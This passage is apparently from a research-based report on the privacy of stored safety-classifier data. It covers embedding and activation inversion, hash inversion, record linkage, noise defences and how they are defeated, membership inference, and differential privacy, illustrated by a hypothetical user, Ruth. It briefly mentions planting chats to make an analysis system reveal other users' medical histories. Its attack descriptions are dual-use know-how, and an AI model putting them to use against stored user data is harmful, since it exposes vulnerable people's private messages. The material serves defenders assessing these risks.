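The researchers tested translations by checking which of 8,192 genuine embeddings was closest to each translated one. The closest embedding was the correct match 82% to 100% of the time, depending on the pair of models. For one pair, accuracy was 92% when the translator had a million embeddings from the unknown model, 81% when it had 50,000 and only 1% when it had 10,000. A provider with millions of users would store more than enough embeddings for accurate translation.

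Reading the translated embeddings is harder. On medical records, Jha and colleagues took the ten of 2,673 disease descriptions closest to each translated embedding and checked whether at least one applied to the patient. When the two models had different underlying designs, the attack succeeded for 9% to 36% of records. Someone who knew the right model could have succeeded for 76% to 100%. Keeping the embedding model secret therefore makes the attack succeed much less often, but doesn't prevent it.

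The researchers also tried to reconstruct 50 emails from the collapsed energy company Enron. For some pairs of models, GPT-4o judged that as many as 80% of the reconstructions revealed some information about the email. This is a lenient standard, and the reconstructions were garbled, but some contained names or the subject of a financial report. The researchers had trained the translator on two sets of texts from the same public collection. An intruder would have to find public text resembling the stolen messages, and a poor match might make the attack less accurate.

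### Activations can give back the exact text

A provider that trains probes may want to store the activations the probes work on, which are riskier to keep than embeddings. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that if a standard language model's training starts from random weights in the usual way, the probability that two different prompts produce the same activations at the last token is zero. They also compared the activations of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two alike.

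Activations provably identify the prompt, and Nikolaou and colleagues give a method for finding it, called SipIt. The attacker needs the activations at every token from one layer. Because a language model reads tokens in order, the activation at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. The attacker can therefore try tokens from the vocabulary until one produces the first activation. With the first token known, finding the second again requires searching only over single tokens, and the same is true for each later token.

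For a 16-token message and a model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, SipIt needs at most about two million attempts (16 × 128,000), and usually far fewer because it tries the most likely tokens first. Someone who had only the last activation and tried every possible message would face about 10^82 combinations. Nikolaou and colleagues leave open whether a faster method exists for that case.

SipIt exactly recovered all 100 test prompts from the activations of GPT-2, a small model, taking 28 seconds on average for 20 tokens. It also recovered 50 prompts of 10 tokens from two larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, whose weights had been rounded to four bits. The Llama prompts took about nine minutes each. The method still works when the activations contain small errors, as long as each error is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates.

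The result applies directly to some safety data. Google's probe for cyberattack requests scores each token separately, so its developers need the activations for every token. If they save them, anyone with those activations and the model's weights could in principle recover the prompts. An outsider without the weights couldn't use SipIt, but a provider's own engineers often have the weights. Deleting Ruth's message after saving its activations would therefore do little to protect it from them.

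The provider could instead save only the average of the features across all tokens. SipIt can't use this average because it matches tokens one at a time. But Google found that a probe that averages across tokens misses almost all attacks hidden in long prompts.

### Image hashes show the outline of a picture

A perceptual hash is much smaller than an embedding. Meta's PDQ, for example, reduces any image to 256 bits. Microsoft's PhotoDNA produces longer hashes, and the company initially said that nobody could reconstruct a picture from them. A blog post later challenged this, according to *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024). The paper also found that earlier studies disagreed about what hashes reveal. Some had identified the kind of object in a picture from hashes made by another system, NeuralHash, while one had failed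 to do this with PhotoDNA.

*Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) tested this more directly by training an image generator on 1,000 pictures and their hashes, then using it to reconstruct pictures from new hashes. The best reconstructions from PhotoDNA hashes matched the originals perfectly by the study's measure, and the best from PDQ and NeuralHash scored 96.88% on the same measure. The study concludes that organisations should treat hashes as being as sensitive as the images.

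That recommendation is prudent, but the percentages are easy to misread. The measure was itself a perceptual hash, so a score of 100% means that the two pictures have the same broad pattern of light and dark, not that a person would recognise the face. A 256-bit hash can't hold a face in detail, so the generator fills in the rest from the pictures it was trained on. The clearer risk is that anyone with a copy of a picture can compute its hash and check whether it is in the database.

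An image embedding can reveal what the person in the image looks like. *On the Importance of Encrypting Deep Features* (Ni, Huttunen and Rahtu, 2021) describes attacks on models that recognise the same pedestrian on different cameras. The attacks used the stored features to predict descriptive attributes of the people far better than guessing would, and to produce recognisable pictures of them, without access to the models' training data. A provider that stores embeddings of users' photographs should expect the same sort of attack.

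### Learning a fact without the sentence

An attacker can infer whether Ruth harms herself without recovering her exact words. The attacker can embed a few thousand invented messages, half of them about self-harm, train a small classifier on those embeddings and run it on her stored embedding. This attack, called attribute inference, uses the same method as the safety classifier. The embeddings are useful for training only because they show which messages are about self-harm, so any protection that hid this from an attacker would also hide it from the provider's training program. A protection that keeps the embeddings useful can hide only other facts, such as where Ruth works.

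Inversion can recover those other facts too. *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether inverting embeddings of hospital notes recovered particular sensitive words. The attack recovered the patient's sex in 88% of cases, diseases in 70% and symptoms in 83%. These rates are much higher than Elaasar and Lopes's exact-recovery rates for most categories, partly because recovering one word is easier than recovering a whole sentence.

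### Harmless labels can add up

A single label is safer than a single embedding, but a sequence of labels from one account can identify its owner. Matching records to a person by combining them with facts from elsewhere is called linkage. Suppose the provider has a million accounts and stores a topic label and a date for each message under an account code. One of its engineers remembers when his neighbour Ruth told him she had asked the chatbot for help with a cancelled train, a birthday cake, a parking fine and a broken boiler. He could search for accounts with those topics on those dates, and hers may be the only match.

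Suppose each label applies to one account in 100 on a given day, and the four labels are unrelated. The engineer searches for accounts that match what he knows.

| Facts he uses | Other accounts expected to match |
|---|---|
| None | About 1,000,000 |
| Train | 10,000 |
| Train and cake | 100 |
| Train, cake and fine | 1 |
| All four | 0.01 |

The account that matches all four facts is almost certainly Ruth's, and he can then read the rest of her labels, including "self-harm, current, first person". He might need a fifth or sixth fact, though, because real topics are related. For example, someone who asks about trains may be more likely to ask about parking.

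A sequence can also reveal a condition that no single label names. Suppose 1% of the million users have epilepsy. In a typical month, 60% of them ask about sleep, 60% about when to take medication and 60% about driving rules, compared with 10% of everyone else for each topic. If the topics are independent within each group, 2,160 people with epilepsy will have all three labels (10,000 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), and so will 990 people without it (990,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Anyone with all three labels has about a 69% chance of having epilepsy, up from 1%. The chance would be lower if people without epilepsy who ask about medication also tended to ask about sleep.

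The stricter design for Ruth's records prevents the engineer's search because it replaces her account code with a random number for each record and keeps only the week. Twelve labels and 52 weeks make 624 combinations, so a million records a year would average about 1,600 per combination. Rare labels would have smaller groups. If one record in 2,000 had the label for suicidal thoughts, each week's group would have about ten records.

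If the provider also keeps embeddings, though, an attacker may be able to group the records again. Several messages that mention night shifts at Harrow Lane would probably have similar embeddings, and the attacker could guess that one person wrote them. A provider that relies on random record numbers for protection should therefore test whether an attacker could group its records by their embeddings.

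### Noise, and how to remove it

The simplest defence is to add a small random number to every value in an embedding before storing it. This barely affects comparisons between the meanings of texts, but it disrupts the fine differences that vec2text uses to correct its guesses. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases*, tested this defence on ten collections of short texts. On one collection, of scientific abstracts, the noise reduced the attack's BLEU score from 0.80 to 0.05, with almost no loss in search quality.

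Such tests are flawed because the attacker does nothing to counter the noise. Vec2text fails partly because it compares two noisy embeddings, the stolen one and that of its latest guess. Suppose the noise in each of 768 values has a standard deviation of 0.01. The noise shifts each embedding by about 0.28 (0.01 × √768) and the difference between two noisy embeddings by about 0.39. As the guess improves, the real difference shrinks and the noise starts to dominate the corrections.

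Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, published in August, describe an attack that first removes some of the noise from both embeddings. The obvious way to train a denoiser is to show it noisy embeddings alongside clean ones, but their attacker has no clean ones. Instead, they use a 1981 result by the statistician Charles Stein. If *y* is a noisy embedding with *d* values, *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise and *h* is the denoiser, the denoiser's average squared error against the hidden clean embedding equals the average of

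‖h(y) − y‖² + 2σ² div h(y) − dσ²

where div h(y) measures how strongly the output reacts to small changes in the input. Every part of this formula can be computed without the clean embedding. To check it, take a "denoiser" that returns its input unchanged. The first term is zero and div h(y) is *d*, which leaves dσ², exactly the amount of noise that was there to begin with. Training looks for a denoiser with a lower value.

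After training the denoiser alone, the researchers trained it together with the inverter so that it would preserve the details most useful for reconstructing text. The table gives BLEU scores for texts of up to 32 tokens. The first row is for GTR-base and texts similar to the training texts, and the other rows are for kinds of text that the attack had not been trained on.

| Texts | No noise | Noise, vec2text trained on noisy embeddings | Noise, denoising attack |
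|---|---|---|---|
| Web questions and passages | 0.63 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| Toxic prompts | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Medical exam questions | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| News | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

The toxic prompts are the closest of these to stored safety data, and the denoising attack recovered nearly as much from them as if there had been no noise. On another embedding model, GTE-base, the attack raised the score for familiar texts from 0.12 to 0.32, compared with 0.44 without noise.

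The attack assumes that the attacker can embed texts of their choice with the same noise and knows that the noise is Gaussian (follows a bell curve), but not how strong it is. They can estimate the noise's standard deviation to within about 1% by embedding one text ten times and measuring how much the results vary. Secretly varying the strength wouldn't protect the records much either. An attack trained for a standard deviation of 0.01 still scored 0.40 when the standard deviation was 0.02. Much more noise would stop the attack, but it would also make the embeddings less useful for training.

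A provider that adds noise to stored features should add it once and keep the result. If it recomputed the features every month with new noise, an attacker who obtained 25 versions could average them and reduce the noise to a fifth of its original level.

Rounding has a similar weakness. Seputis and colleagues stored each value in eight bits instead of 32, which lowered BLEU from 0.59 to 0.19 on one collection and from 0.36 to 0.27 on another. Search quality hardly changed. But they used existing versions of vec2text that had never been trained on rounded embeddings, and an attacker could train a new version on them.

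### Noise aimed at particular facts

Tsai and colleagues add more noise to the embedding values that carry a chosen kind of fact. To protect diseases, for example, they collect sentences that mention a disease and make copies with the disease words removed. They then train a small classifier to tell the two sets apart from their embeddings, penalizing it for using many values. They add the most noise to the values the classifier relies on most.

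The table shows how often vec2text recovered sensitive words from the hospital notes at the same overall privacy setting.

| Fact | No protection | Equal noise | Targeted noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 88% | 43% | 28% |
| Disease | 70% | 23% | 18% |
| Symptom | 83% | 38% | 29% |

Targeted noise has a large benefit over equal noise for sex and a modest one for disease. Both kinds of noise substantially lowered the score on a separate test of how well embeddings match people's judgments of sentence similarity, from 74 to 61 with equal noise and to 65 with targeted noise. The noise levels come from a variant of differential privacy, whose guarantees depend on more than how one attack performs.

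Testing only against a sophisticated attack can also make a defence look better than it is. With stronger targeted noise, vec2text's success on one data set fell from 60% to 4%, but the success of a much simpler attack, which only predicts which words appear in the text, fell from 53% to 18%. The tests predate Wang and colleagues' denoising attack, which assumes equal noise in every value and would need changes before anyone could test it against this defence.

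Targeted noise could hide Ruth's workplace or her sister in her messages while leaving the signs of self-harm. But the provider would first have to list every kind of fact to protect. Tsai and colleagues warn that anything missing from the list may get less protection, and users' messages contain facts that nobody would think to list.

Another approach is to blend the numbers for neighbouring tokens before adding noise. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026) reports that when a system averaged blocks of four tokens, an inversion attack that needs no training on the target model recovered almost no meaningful wording. This is only weak evidence that blending protects the text, because in Wang and colleagues' experiments an attack of that type scored only 0.01 on noisy embeddings from which their trained attack recovered much of the text.

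### Secret transformations and encryption

A provider could also disguise its embeddings with a secret operation, such as multiplying every value by a secret number. Feng and colleagues point out that an attacker can easily undo this. For example, multiplying the two-number embedding (3, 4) by a secret 7 gives (21, 28). The attacker divides each value by the new embedding's length, 35, and gets (0.6, 0.8), the same result as dividing the original by its length, 5.

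Secretly rotating all the embeddings would protect against this trick but leave the distances between them unchanged. Vec2vec uses this kind of structure to find its translation, so a rotation may offer little protection once an attacker has tens of thousands of embeddings.

Ni and colleagues propose ShuffleBits, which rearranges the 32 binary digits of each number in a secret order that serves as the key. There are about 2.6 × 10^35 possible orders, and the system can use a new one for every request. Ni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet validated its security. A large number of keys doesn't make a cipher safe if an attacker can find the right one without trying them all. They describe AES, the established encryption standard, as the usual choice, and a provider has little reason to use anything else for stored features.

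Feng and colleagues' own defence replaces the embedding of each document in a search system with the embeddings of ten questions, written by a language model, that the document would answer. Inverting one of these embeddings gives a question instead of the document. Recovery, scored from 0 to 1 by shared words, averaged 0.27, or 0.34 for an attacker who knew about the defence, compared with 0.69 to 0.98 with no protection. A safety team could likewise embed a rewritten version of Ruth's message, though rewriting, like summarising, might lose her indirect wording.

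Standard encryption stops any attacker without the key, even one with a denoiser. It doesn't stop the training engineers in Ruth's example, who can decrypt the embeddings because training requires it.

The provider could let only a training program inside a TEE do that, and the key service would check the program first, as it does for the feature program. Engineers would then receive the finished classifier but never the embeddings, though the classifier can still leak something about its training data. They could no longer search the embeddings for planted or mislabelled records unless they wrote those checks in advance and ran them inside the TEE.

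## Does a trained safety classifier reveal whose records it learned from?

It can, but it usually gives only a hint. Even if the provider deletes Ruth's message, its embedding and its label, training on them has already changed the classifier's weights slightly. Her former partner, who once saw the message on her phone, could submit the same words and check the scores for signs of that change. Hughes and colleagues report an attack that correctly identifies 19% of the conversations in a distress classifier's training set, while wrongly flagging 5% of conversations outside it. How much he could learn about Ruth from such an attack depends mainly on how likely it already was that the provider had trained on her message.

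### Why training leaves a trace

A training program measures the classifier's error on each example with a number called the loss. This is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. If the classifier gives "self-harm" a probability of 0.60 for Ruth's message, the loss is 0.51. If the probability is 0.97, the loss is 0.03.

Training lowers the loss mainly by finding patterns that also apply to other people's messages. When a message is unusual, training may instead fit the weights to its particular wording. The classifier then becomes more confident about that message than about a similar one outside the training set.

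Accuracy figures can hide this difference. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) trained a model to classify small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection. The model correctly classified about 99.9% of its training images and 93.6% of new ones, but its average loss was 71 times as high on the new images.

### Two scores for detecting a training record

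The simplest attack scores a candidate text by the classifier's confidence in the true label:

s_loss = log f(x)_y

Here x is the text, y is its true label, and f(x)_y is the probability the classifier gives to that label. The attacker guesses that texts with high scores were in the training set.

Inferring from a high score that a text was in the training data often fails because some texts are easy for any classifier. A blunt statement of suicidal intent gets a high score whether or not the provider trained on it. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tried this attack on a CIFAR-10 model, using a set of candidate images, half of which were training images. The attack was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of images that looked most like training images, which is slightly worse than chance.

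A better score corrects for how easy the text is. The attacker runs it through a second, "reference" classifier, trained on other records, and subtracts:

s_LiRA = log f(x)_y − log f_ref(x)_y

Suppose both classifiers give the blunt statement a probability of 0.99. The difference between their natural log probabilities is zero, so there is no sign that the statement was in the training data. If the provider's classifier gives Ruth's message 0.97 and the reference gives it 0.60, the difference is 0.48. One possible explanation is that the provider's classifier was trained on her message.

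The original likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), by Carlini and colleagues, trains many "shadow" models, some with the candidate in their training data and some without. It fits a bell curve to the losses in each group and calculates which curve better matches the loss of the model under attack. Jebreel and colleagues used 256 shadow models. Hughes and colleagues used a single reference classifier, which takes much less computation but is probably less precise.

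### How Hughes and colleagues tested safety classifiers

The researchers built classifiers for three kinds of input, and a fourth for all three together. They drew on five public datasets.

| Input | Sources | Records in each training set |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompts | BeaverTails | 2,000 |
| Longer conversations | X-Guard-Train for jailbreaks and toxic dialogue, WildChat for safe examples | 2,000 |
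| Bundles of one person's conversations | ESConv and Psychotherapy Eval for distress, WildChat for safe examples | 800 |
| All three | All of the above | 5,000 |

For each kind of input, they divided the records into five non-overlapping parts. They trained classifier A on one part and classifier B on another, with identical settings. To attack A, they mixed its training records with B's and tried to identify which were A's, using B as the reference. They then swapped the roles of A and B. They used the other three parts to decide when to stop training, calibrate the attack and evaluate it.

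They repeated this with four language models: three versions of Llama, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Gemma 3 with 12 billion. They trained each model both with full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of its existing weights, and with LoRA, which leaves those unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added weights.

The study's new idea was to attack only records near the decision boundary, where a classifier can hardly distinguish safe from unsafe. The attacker scores every candidate with a separate classifier trained on the calibration records, then applies LiRA only to the candidates for which that classifier has the least confidence in the true label. The attacker can select these candidates without knowing which ones are members.

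### What the attack found

According to the study's abstract, the boundary method produced the 19% result, which is 3.5 times what existing attacks achieve alone. That would put the existing attacks at about 5.4%, barely better than flagging 5% of candidates at random. But the only matching figure in the detailed results is 18.9%, for the 3-billion-parameter Llama trained with LoRA, and it appears among the attacks without boundary selection. The 19% may therefore reflect the gain from adding a reference classifier to the simplest score, so it is weak evidence for boundary selection. The attack also only recognises conversations the attacker already has and does not reconstruct any.

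The next table gives the share of training records that LiRA recognised at a 5% false-positive rate, without boundary selection.

| Model | Single prompts, LoRA | Single prompts, full | Bundles, LoRA | Bundles, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | 14.3% | 49.1% | 16.3% | 15.4% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 17.0% | 49.1% | 18.9% | 11.8% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 16.4% | 44.0% | 18.4% | 7.1% |
| Gemma, 12 billion | 8.6% | 32.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

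The fully fine-tuned Llama models had the worst leak, nearly half of the single prompts, which fits the common view that full fine-tuning gives a model more room to memorise. But on bundles, all three Llama models leaked more with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, so a provider can't assume that LoRA is always safer. Gemma leaked less than the Llama models in all four columns, but the study included only one Gemma model, so it is unclear whether its size or its design was responsible.

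For boundary selection, the study mainly reports the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random training record scores higher than a random outside record. Guessing gives 0.5. Choosing records near the boundary raised the AUC in every configuration. For unsafe records, it rose by 0.04 to 0.08 with LoRA and by 0.08 to 0.18 with full fine-tuning. For bundles showing distress, it rose above 0.75.

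Categories that require more subjective judgment tended to leak more. In BeaverTails, the AUC for controversial topics ranged from 0.66 to 0.73 across the four models. With the 3-billion-parameter Llama, hate speech reached 0.74, while financial crime, drug abuse and privacy violations ranged from 0.55 to 0.69.

In a depression-screening test on Reddit posts, boundary selection also raised LiRA's AUC, from between 0.61 and 0.65 to 0.87. At a 5% false-positive rate, the attack recognised 37.5% of the training posts. But the boundary sets held only 20 examples per label, so the false-positive rate was measured on about 40 posts from outside the training data. Even an attack that wrongly flagged none of 40 could have an actual false-positive rate of up to about 7%. Boundary records do seem to leak more, since the result recurs across models and datasets, but the exact rates are uncertain.

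This finding is awkward for developers because records near the boundary are often the ones they most want. OpenAI's team chose texts that scored near 0.5 when it built its early classifier. Ruth's indirect wording makes her message more useful for training, and probably easier to recognise afterwards as training data.

### How often a positive result is right

A false-positive rate of 5% means that the test wrongly flags 5% of the candidates outside the training set, so the number of false alarms depends on how many of those candidates there are. It doesn't mean that 95% of flagged candidates were in the training set. At one point, Hughes and colleagues mistakenly describe the 5% as a share of flagged candidates.

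If π is the share of candidates that were in the training set, T is the share of those that the attack recognises and F is the false-positive rate, the chance that a positive result is right is

πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

The table applies this to 10,000 candidates, with T at 19% and F at 5%.

| Candidates in the training set | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Chance that a positive is right |
|---|---|---|---|
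| 5,000 (one in two) | 950 | 250 | 79% |
| 1,000 (one in ten) | 190 | 450 | 30% |
| 100 (one in a hundred) | 19 | 495 | 4% |

A positive result multiplies the odds of membership by 3.8 (19 divided by 5), whatever they were before. A negative result hardly changes them. For example, a 50% chance of membership falls to 46%.

Researchers usually test membership inference attacks on a set of records, half of which were in the training data. *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (2024) argues that this practice has led many papers to exaggerate the danger, because in nearly any realistic attack most of the records tested would not have been in the training data.

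### Which attackers face which odds

The case of Ruth's former partner is near the bottom of the table. Even if he knows that she sent the message, the provider may train on only one in a hundred of the messages it could use, in which case a positive result would be right 4% of the time. If he also doubts that she sent it, the figure is lower.

If an intruder stole the pool from which the provider chose its training records, each record in it might have a one in two chance of having been used. But that intruder already has the messages and knows they came from the provider, so learning which ones the provider selected adds little. A customer who suspects that a provider trained on its data without permission may also have a fairly high chance of being right. A single result from a test that is right 79% of the time would justify asking questions, but would not prove a breach.

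Someone who has many messages from one person can infer much more reliably whether the classifier was trained on them. Suppose Ruth's former partner copied 100 of her messages, and the provider trained either on all of them or on none. He would expect about 19 positives if it trained on them and about 5 if it did not. The chance of seeing at least 12 would be about 97% if it trained on them and 0.4% if it did not. If he initially put the chance that her messages were used at 1%, a count of 12 or more would raise it to about 70%. These figures assume that errors on different messages are unrelated, which is optimistic for messages by the same writer. A provider could reduce the risk by limiting how many records it takes from each account.

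An attacker can also set a stricter threshold to flag fewer candidates with more confidence. Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020) combined two signals this way in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, and most of the records they flagged were members, even when members were rare. Carlini and colleagues argue that researchers should judge attacks at false-positive rates of 0.1% or less. An attack that identifies one user in a thousand with certainty and guesses about everyone else is barely better than chance on average, but it still exposes that user.

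Setting a strict threshold is hard because the attacker doesn't know which records are members and has to set it using shadow models. When Jebreel and colleagues aimed for a false-positive rate of 0.001% on a well-trained CIFAR-10 model, the actual rate averaged 0.033%. When one in a hundred candidates was a member, an average of 67% of positive results were correct, but this varied widely between models. The attack recognised only a tiny fraction of the members at that threshold.

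### What the attacker needs

The attack by Hughes and colleagues requires the exact text of the record, its true label, the classifier's probabilities and a reference classifier. Most strangers wouldn't have the exact text. Someone who only suspects that Ruth harms herself has no message to test. Her former partner does, but if he remembers only the gist, he would have to try many wordings, and the study didn't test how well that works.

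Hughes and colleagues suggest using a public safety classifier, such as Meta's Llama Guard, as the reference. Their own reference was a much closer match, with the same design, the same training settings and records from the same sources. Jebreel and colleagues cite earlier findings that even mild mismatches can increase false positives. Hughes and colleagues trained each classifier on at most 5,000 records. They acknowledge that a commercial classifier trained on far more may memorise differently, and that much of their conversation data was synthetic.

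Other attacks suggest that the danger could be greater when an attacker has more access. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) describes an attack on models that generate text. The attack looks only at tokens that the model fails to predict, and checks whether fine-tuning still raised the probability of the correct token. At a 1% false-positive rate, it recognised 99.0% of the news articles used to train a fully fine-tuned Llama 2, and 17.6% when the model was fine-tuned with LoRA. For the much smaller GPT-2, it recognised 82.6% with full fine-tuning and 1.5% with LoRA.

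That attack needs the probabilities of every token, which a service that returns only one score doesn't provide. An employee with the weights could compute them, and so could anyone else if the provider published the model. Even then, a classifier trained only to predict labels may retain less of the wording of its training texts.

### Scores, blocks and refusals

Some services do return scores. OpenAI's free moderation service gives developers a score between 0 and 1 for each category, including one for people who say they are harming themselves or intend to. The attack uses this kind of output, although nobody has shown that it works on OpenAI's classifier.

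Other services reveal less. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, when a safety classifier stops one of Claude's responses, the developer receives a refusal, a category such as "cyber" and a short explanation, but no score. From this alone, Ruth's former partner couldn't tell a score of 0.97 from one of 0.60 if both were above the threshold.

He could still estimate the classifier's confidence by changing the message and seeing when the outcome changes. Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues found in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) that classifiers tend to keep the same label through larger changes when the original was a training record. He might submit 200 altered versions of Ruth's message, count how many still bring up the helpline banner, and then do the same with a reference classifier.

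On several collections of non-text data, the method came within four percentage points of attacks that had access to the scores, but it needed 10,000 queries. The experiments also used small training sets, which made memorisation likely, and measured average accuracy on candidates half of whom were members. *OSLO* (2024), which proposes a version that needs only one query, notes that earlier attacks of this kind performed poorly at low false-positive rates.

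For language models, the danger depends on the stage of training. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier attacks using only a model's text output worked poorly on the enormous datasets used in initial training, where the model trains on each text only a few times. The same attacks were highly effective on the smaller datasets used in fine-tuning, which is how developers usually turn a language model into a safety classifier.

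Returning only the decision to block, without scores, therefore makes the attack slower and easier to notice. A provider can limit the number of queries and watch for accounts that send hundreds of near-copies of one message, which it may already do to catch best-of-N jailbreaking. However, honest developers also lose the scores, which they may need to set their own thresholds. Hiding the scores also does not stop an employee or intruder who can run the classifier directly.

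### Adding noise to the scores

A provider that wants to keep offering scores can add random noise to them. Hughes and colleagues added noise to the classifier's raw outputs before converting them to probabilities. At noise scales up to 0.1, the attack's AUC fell by 2 to 5 percentage points, while the classifier lost less than one point of accuracy. At a scale of 0.5, the AUC for the smallest Llama fell from 0.87 to 0.70. That is a large improvement, but 0.70 is still well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and the loss of accuracy varied considerably between models.

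The tests don't appear to include an attacker who submits the same message repeatedly. If the service added new noise each time, the attacker could average most of it away, as with stored embeddings. The provider could use a secret key to derive the noise from the text, so the same message always got the same score, but the attacker could still get new noise by adding a comma or a space.

*MemGuard* (2019), an older defence, shows how such protection can fail. It adds noise to a model's scores to make an attacker's program guess at random, but never changes the label. Choquette-Choo and colleagues defeated it by using only the labels. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020) also found that models with this kind of protection leaked more than their designers had estimated, because the original tests had not considered attackers who adapt to the defence.

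### Changing the training instead

A filter that looks for unusual texts would miss the riskiest records if a provider tried to remove them before training. Hughes and colleagues compared these boundary records with other records using three kinds of embedding and found no significant difference. A provider could find them with a second classifier, as the attacker does, but removing them would discard its most instructive examples.

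A provider also cannot rely on running the attack once and removing the records it identifies. Jebreel and colleagues found that at very low false-positive rates, the set of vulnerable records changed substantially when they repeated the training. The ranking of records by risk was more stable, though less so for the few records at the top.

Reducing memorisation across the whole training set works better. Jebreel and colleagues randomly altered the training images, switched off random parts of the network during training and penalised large weights. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the share of CIFAR-10 training images that LiRA identified fell from 10.3% to 2.7%. Starting from a model already trained on other images reduced it to 0.5%. Accuracy on new images also rose, from 93.6% to 97.0%. They also found that the ratio of the loss on new records to the loss on training records closely tracked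 the attack's success, and a provider can calculate this ratio without mounting an attack.

How a provider makes up for a shortage of distress examples also affects how much the classifier reveals about its training records. Hughes and colleagues compared copying the scarce records with having a language model paraphrase them. Using each record four times raised the boundary attack's average AUC by 0.14, with a highest AUC of 0.955. Paraphrasing the records to produce the same number of examples lowered the average AUC by 0.10 and still improved the classifier's accuracy.

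Paraphrasing calls for caution because Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that training on altered copies of images could increase leakage when the attacker also submitted altered copies. Hughes and colleagues describe testing only the original texts. Someone who submitted several paraphrases of Ruth's message and combined the scores might recover some of the lost signal.

Unlike these measures, training with differential privacy guarantees a limit on what an attacker can learn, because it restricts how much any one record can change the weights.

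### Why membership alone can do harm

The attacker, Ruth's former partner, already has her message but doesn't know whether she sent it or deleted it. If his attack correctly identifies the message as training data, he would learn that she had asked for help, which could put her in danger if he had forbidden it.

Membership in a training set reveals more when everyone in the set has something in common. Choquette-Choo and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts how cancer patients respond to a drug. Anyone whose record was used to train it has cancer, whatever the record contains. Or suppose a counselling charity trains a classifier only on its clients' messages. If a coworker saw Ruth type "Can we move Thursday to six?" and could tell that the classifier was trained on that harmless message, they would learn that she is in counselling.

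Membership in a general chatbot's training set reveals less, because the set also contains safe messages from people who are not in distress. Membership shows only that the message reached the provider, not who wrote it, so the attacker must already connect the text with Ruth.

The FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, has treated the mere use of a mental health service as sensitive. In its complaint against BetterHelp, an online counselling company, it argued that revealing someone's sign-up would identify them as seeking or receiving mental health treatment. The case concerned data that the company shared with third parties, not inferences from a model. The FTC later finalised an order that requires consent before certain disclosures.

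Wrong results can also do harm. Jebreel and colleagues point out that when many positives are false, people can plausibly deny that their records were in the training set. That might help Ruth in court, but it would help her much less with a former partner who sees a high score and doesn't know how often high scores are wrong.

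## What does differential privacy guarantee, and what does it cost?

Differential privacy (DP) guarantees that a published result, such as a trained classifier, would have been almost as likely if any one record had been left out. This limits every membership inference attack, including those not yet invented. The limit is strict only when a parameter called epsilon is small, but a small epsilon reduces accuracy most on rare cases, which are often the ones a safety classifier has to catch.

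### The definition

DP is a property of procedures that involve chance, such as a training program that adds random noise. Let *D* be a dataset, *D′* the same dataset with one record added or removed, *M* the procedure and *S* any set of possible results. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every choice of *D*, *D′* and *S*,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Adding or removing one record can raise the probability of a result to at most e^ε times what it was, plus a small allowance called delta. When epsilon (ε) is 1, e^ε is about 2.7.

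Suppose the provider publishes a weekly count of self-harm messages with noise added. The true count is 11 with Ruth's message and 10 without it. The noise is a whole number *x*, with probability proportional to e^(−ε|x|). At epsilon 1, the provider has a 17.0% chance of publishing "12" if her message is in the data and a 6.3% chance if it isn't. The ratio is 2.7, and no other published number could give stronger evidence that her message was there.

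*LLM-CEG* (2026) describes delta as the small probability that the guarantee fails for an individual record, and sets it well below one divided by the number of records. Delta needs to be this small because even a procedure that published each record in full with a probability of one in a million would satisfy the definition, with an epsilon of 0 and a delta of one in a million. With a million records, it would expose one person on average.

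The inequality must hold for every possible dataset, including one that an attacker has filled with fake records. Annamalai and colleagues attacked a copy of Clio this way, planting chats that made it reveal other people's medical histories. The same limit applies to an attacker who knows every record except Ruth's.

### Later processing, repeated releases and the unit of protection

A differentially private result keeps its guarantee whatever anyone does with it, unless they use the records again. If the provider trains a classifier with DP, Ruth's former partner can submit 10,000 variations of her message, or study the weights directly, and the same limit applies. Adding noise only to a classifier's scores doesn't guarantee this, because he could average the noise away.

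Reusing records weakens the guarantee. Under the simplest rule, the epsilons of separate releases add up, and so do the deltas. A provider that retrains on the same records every month at epsilon 1 reaches epsilon 12 in a year. If each month's training uses only new records, epsilon stays at 1 because each record is used in only one release. For this reason, Google's key service for Recorder tracks how often programs use each upload.

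Developers usually train a model many times to find good settings, and each run on the sensitive records adds to the privacy loss. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) acknowledge in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* that they left repeated runs out of their epsilons. A provider that counts only the final run when it reports epsilon will overstate its protection.

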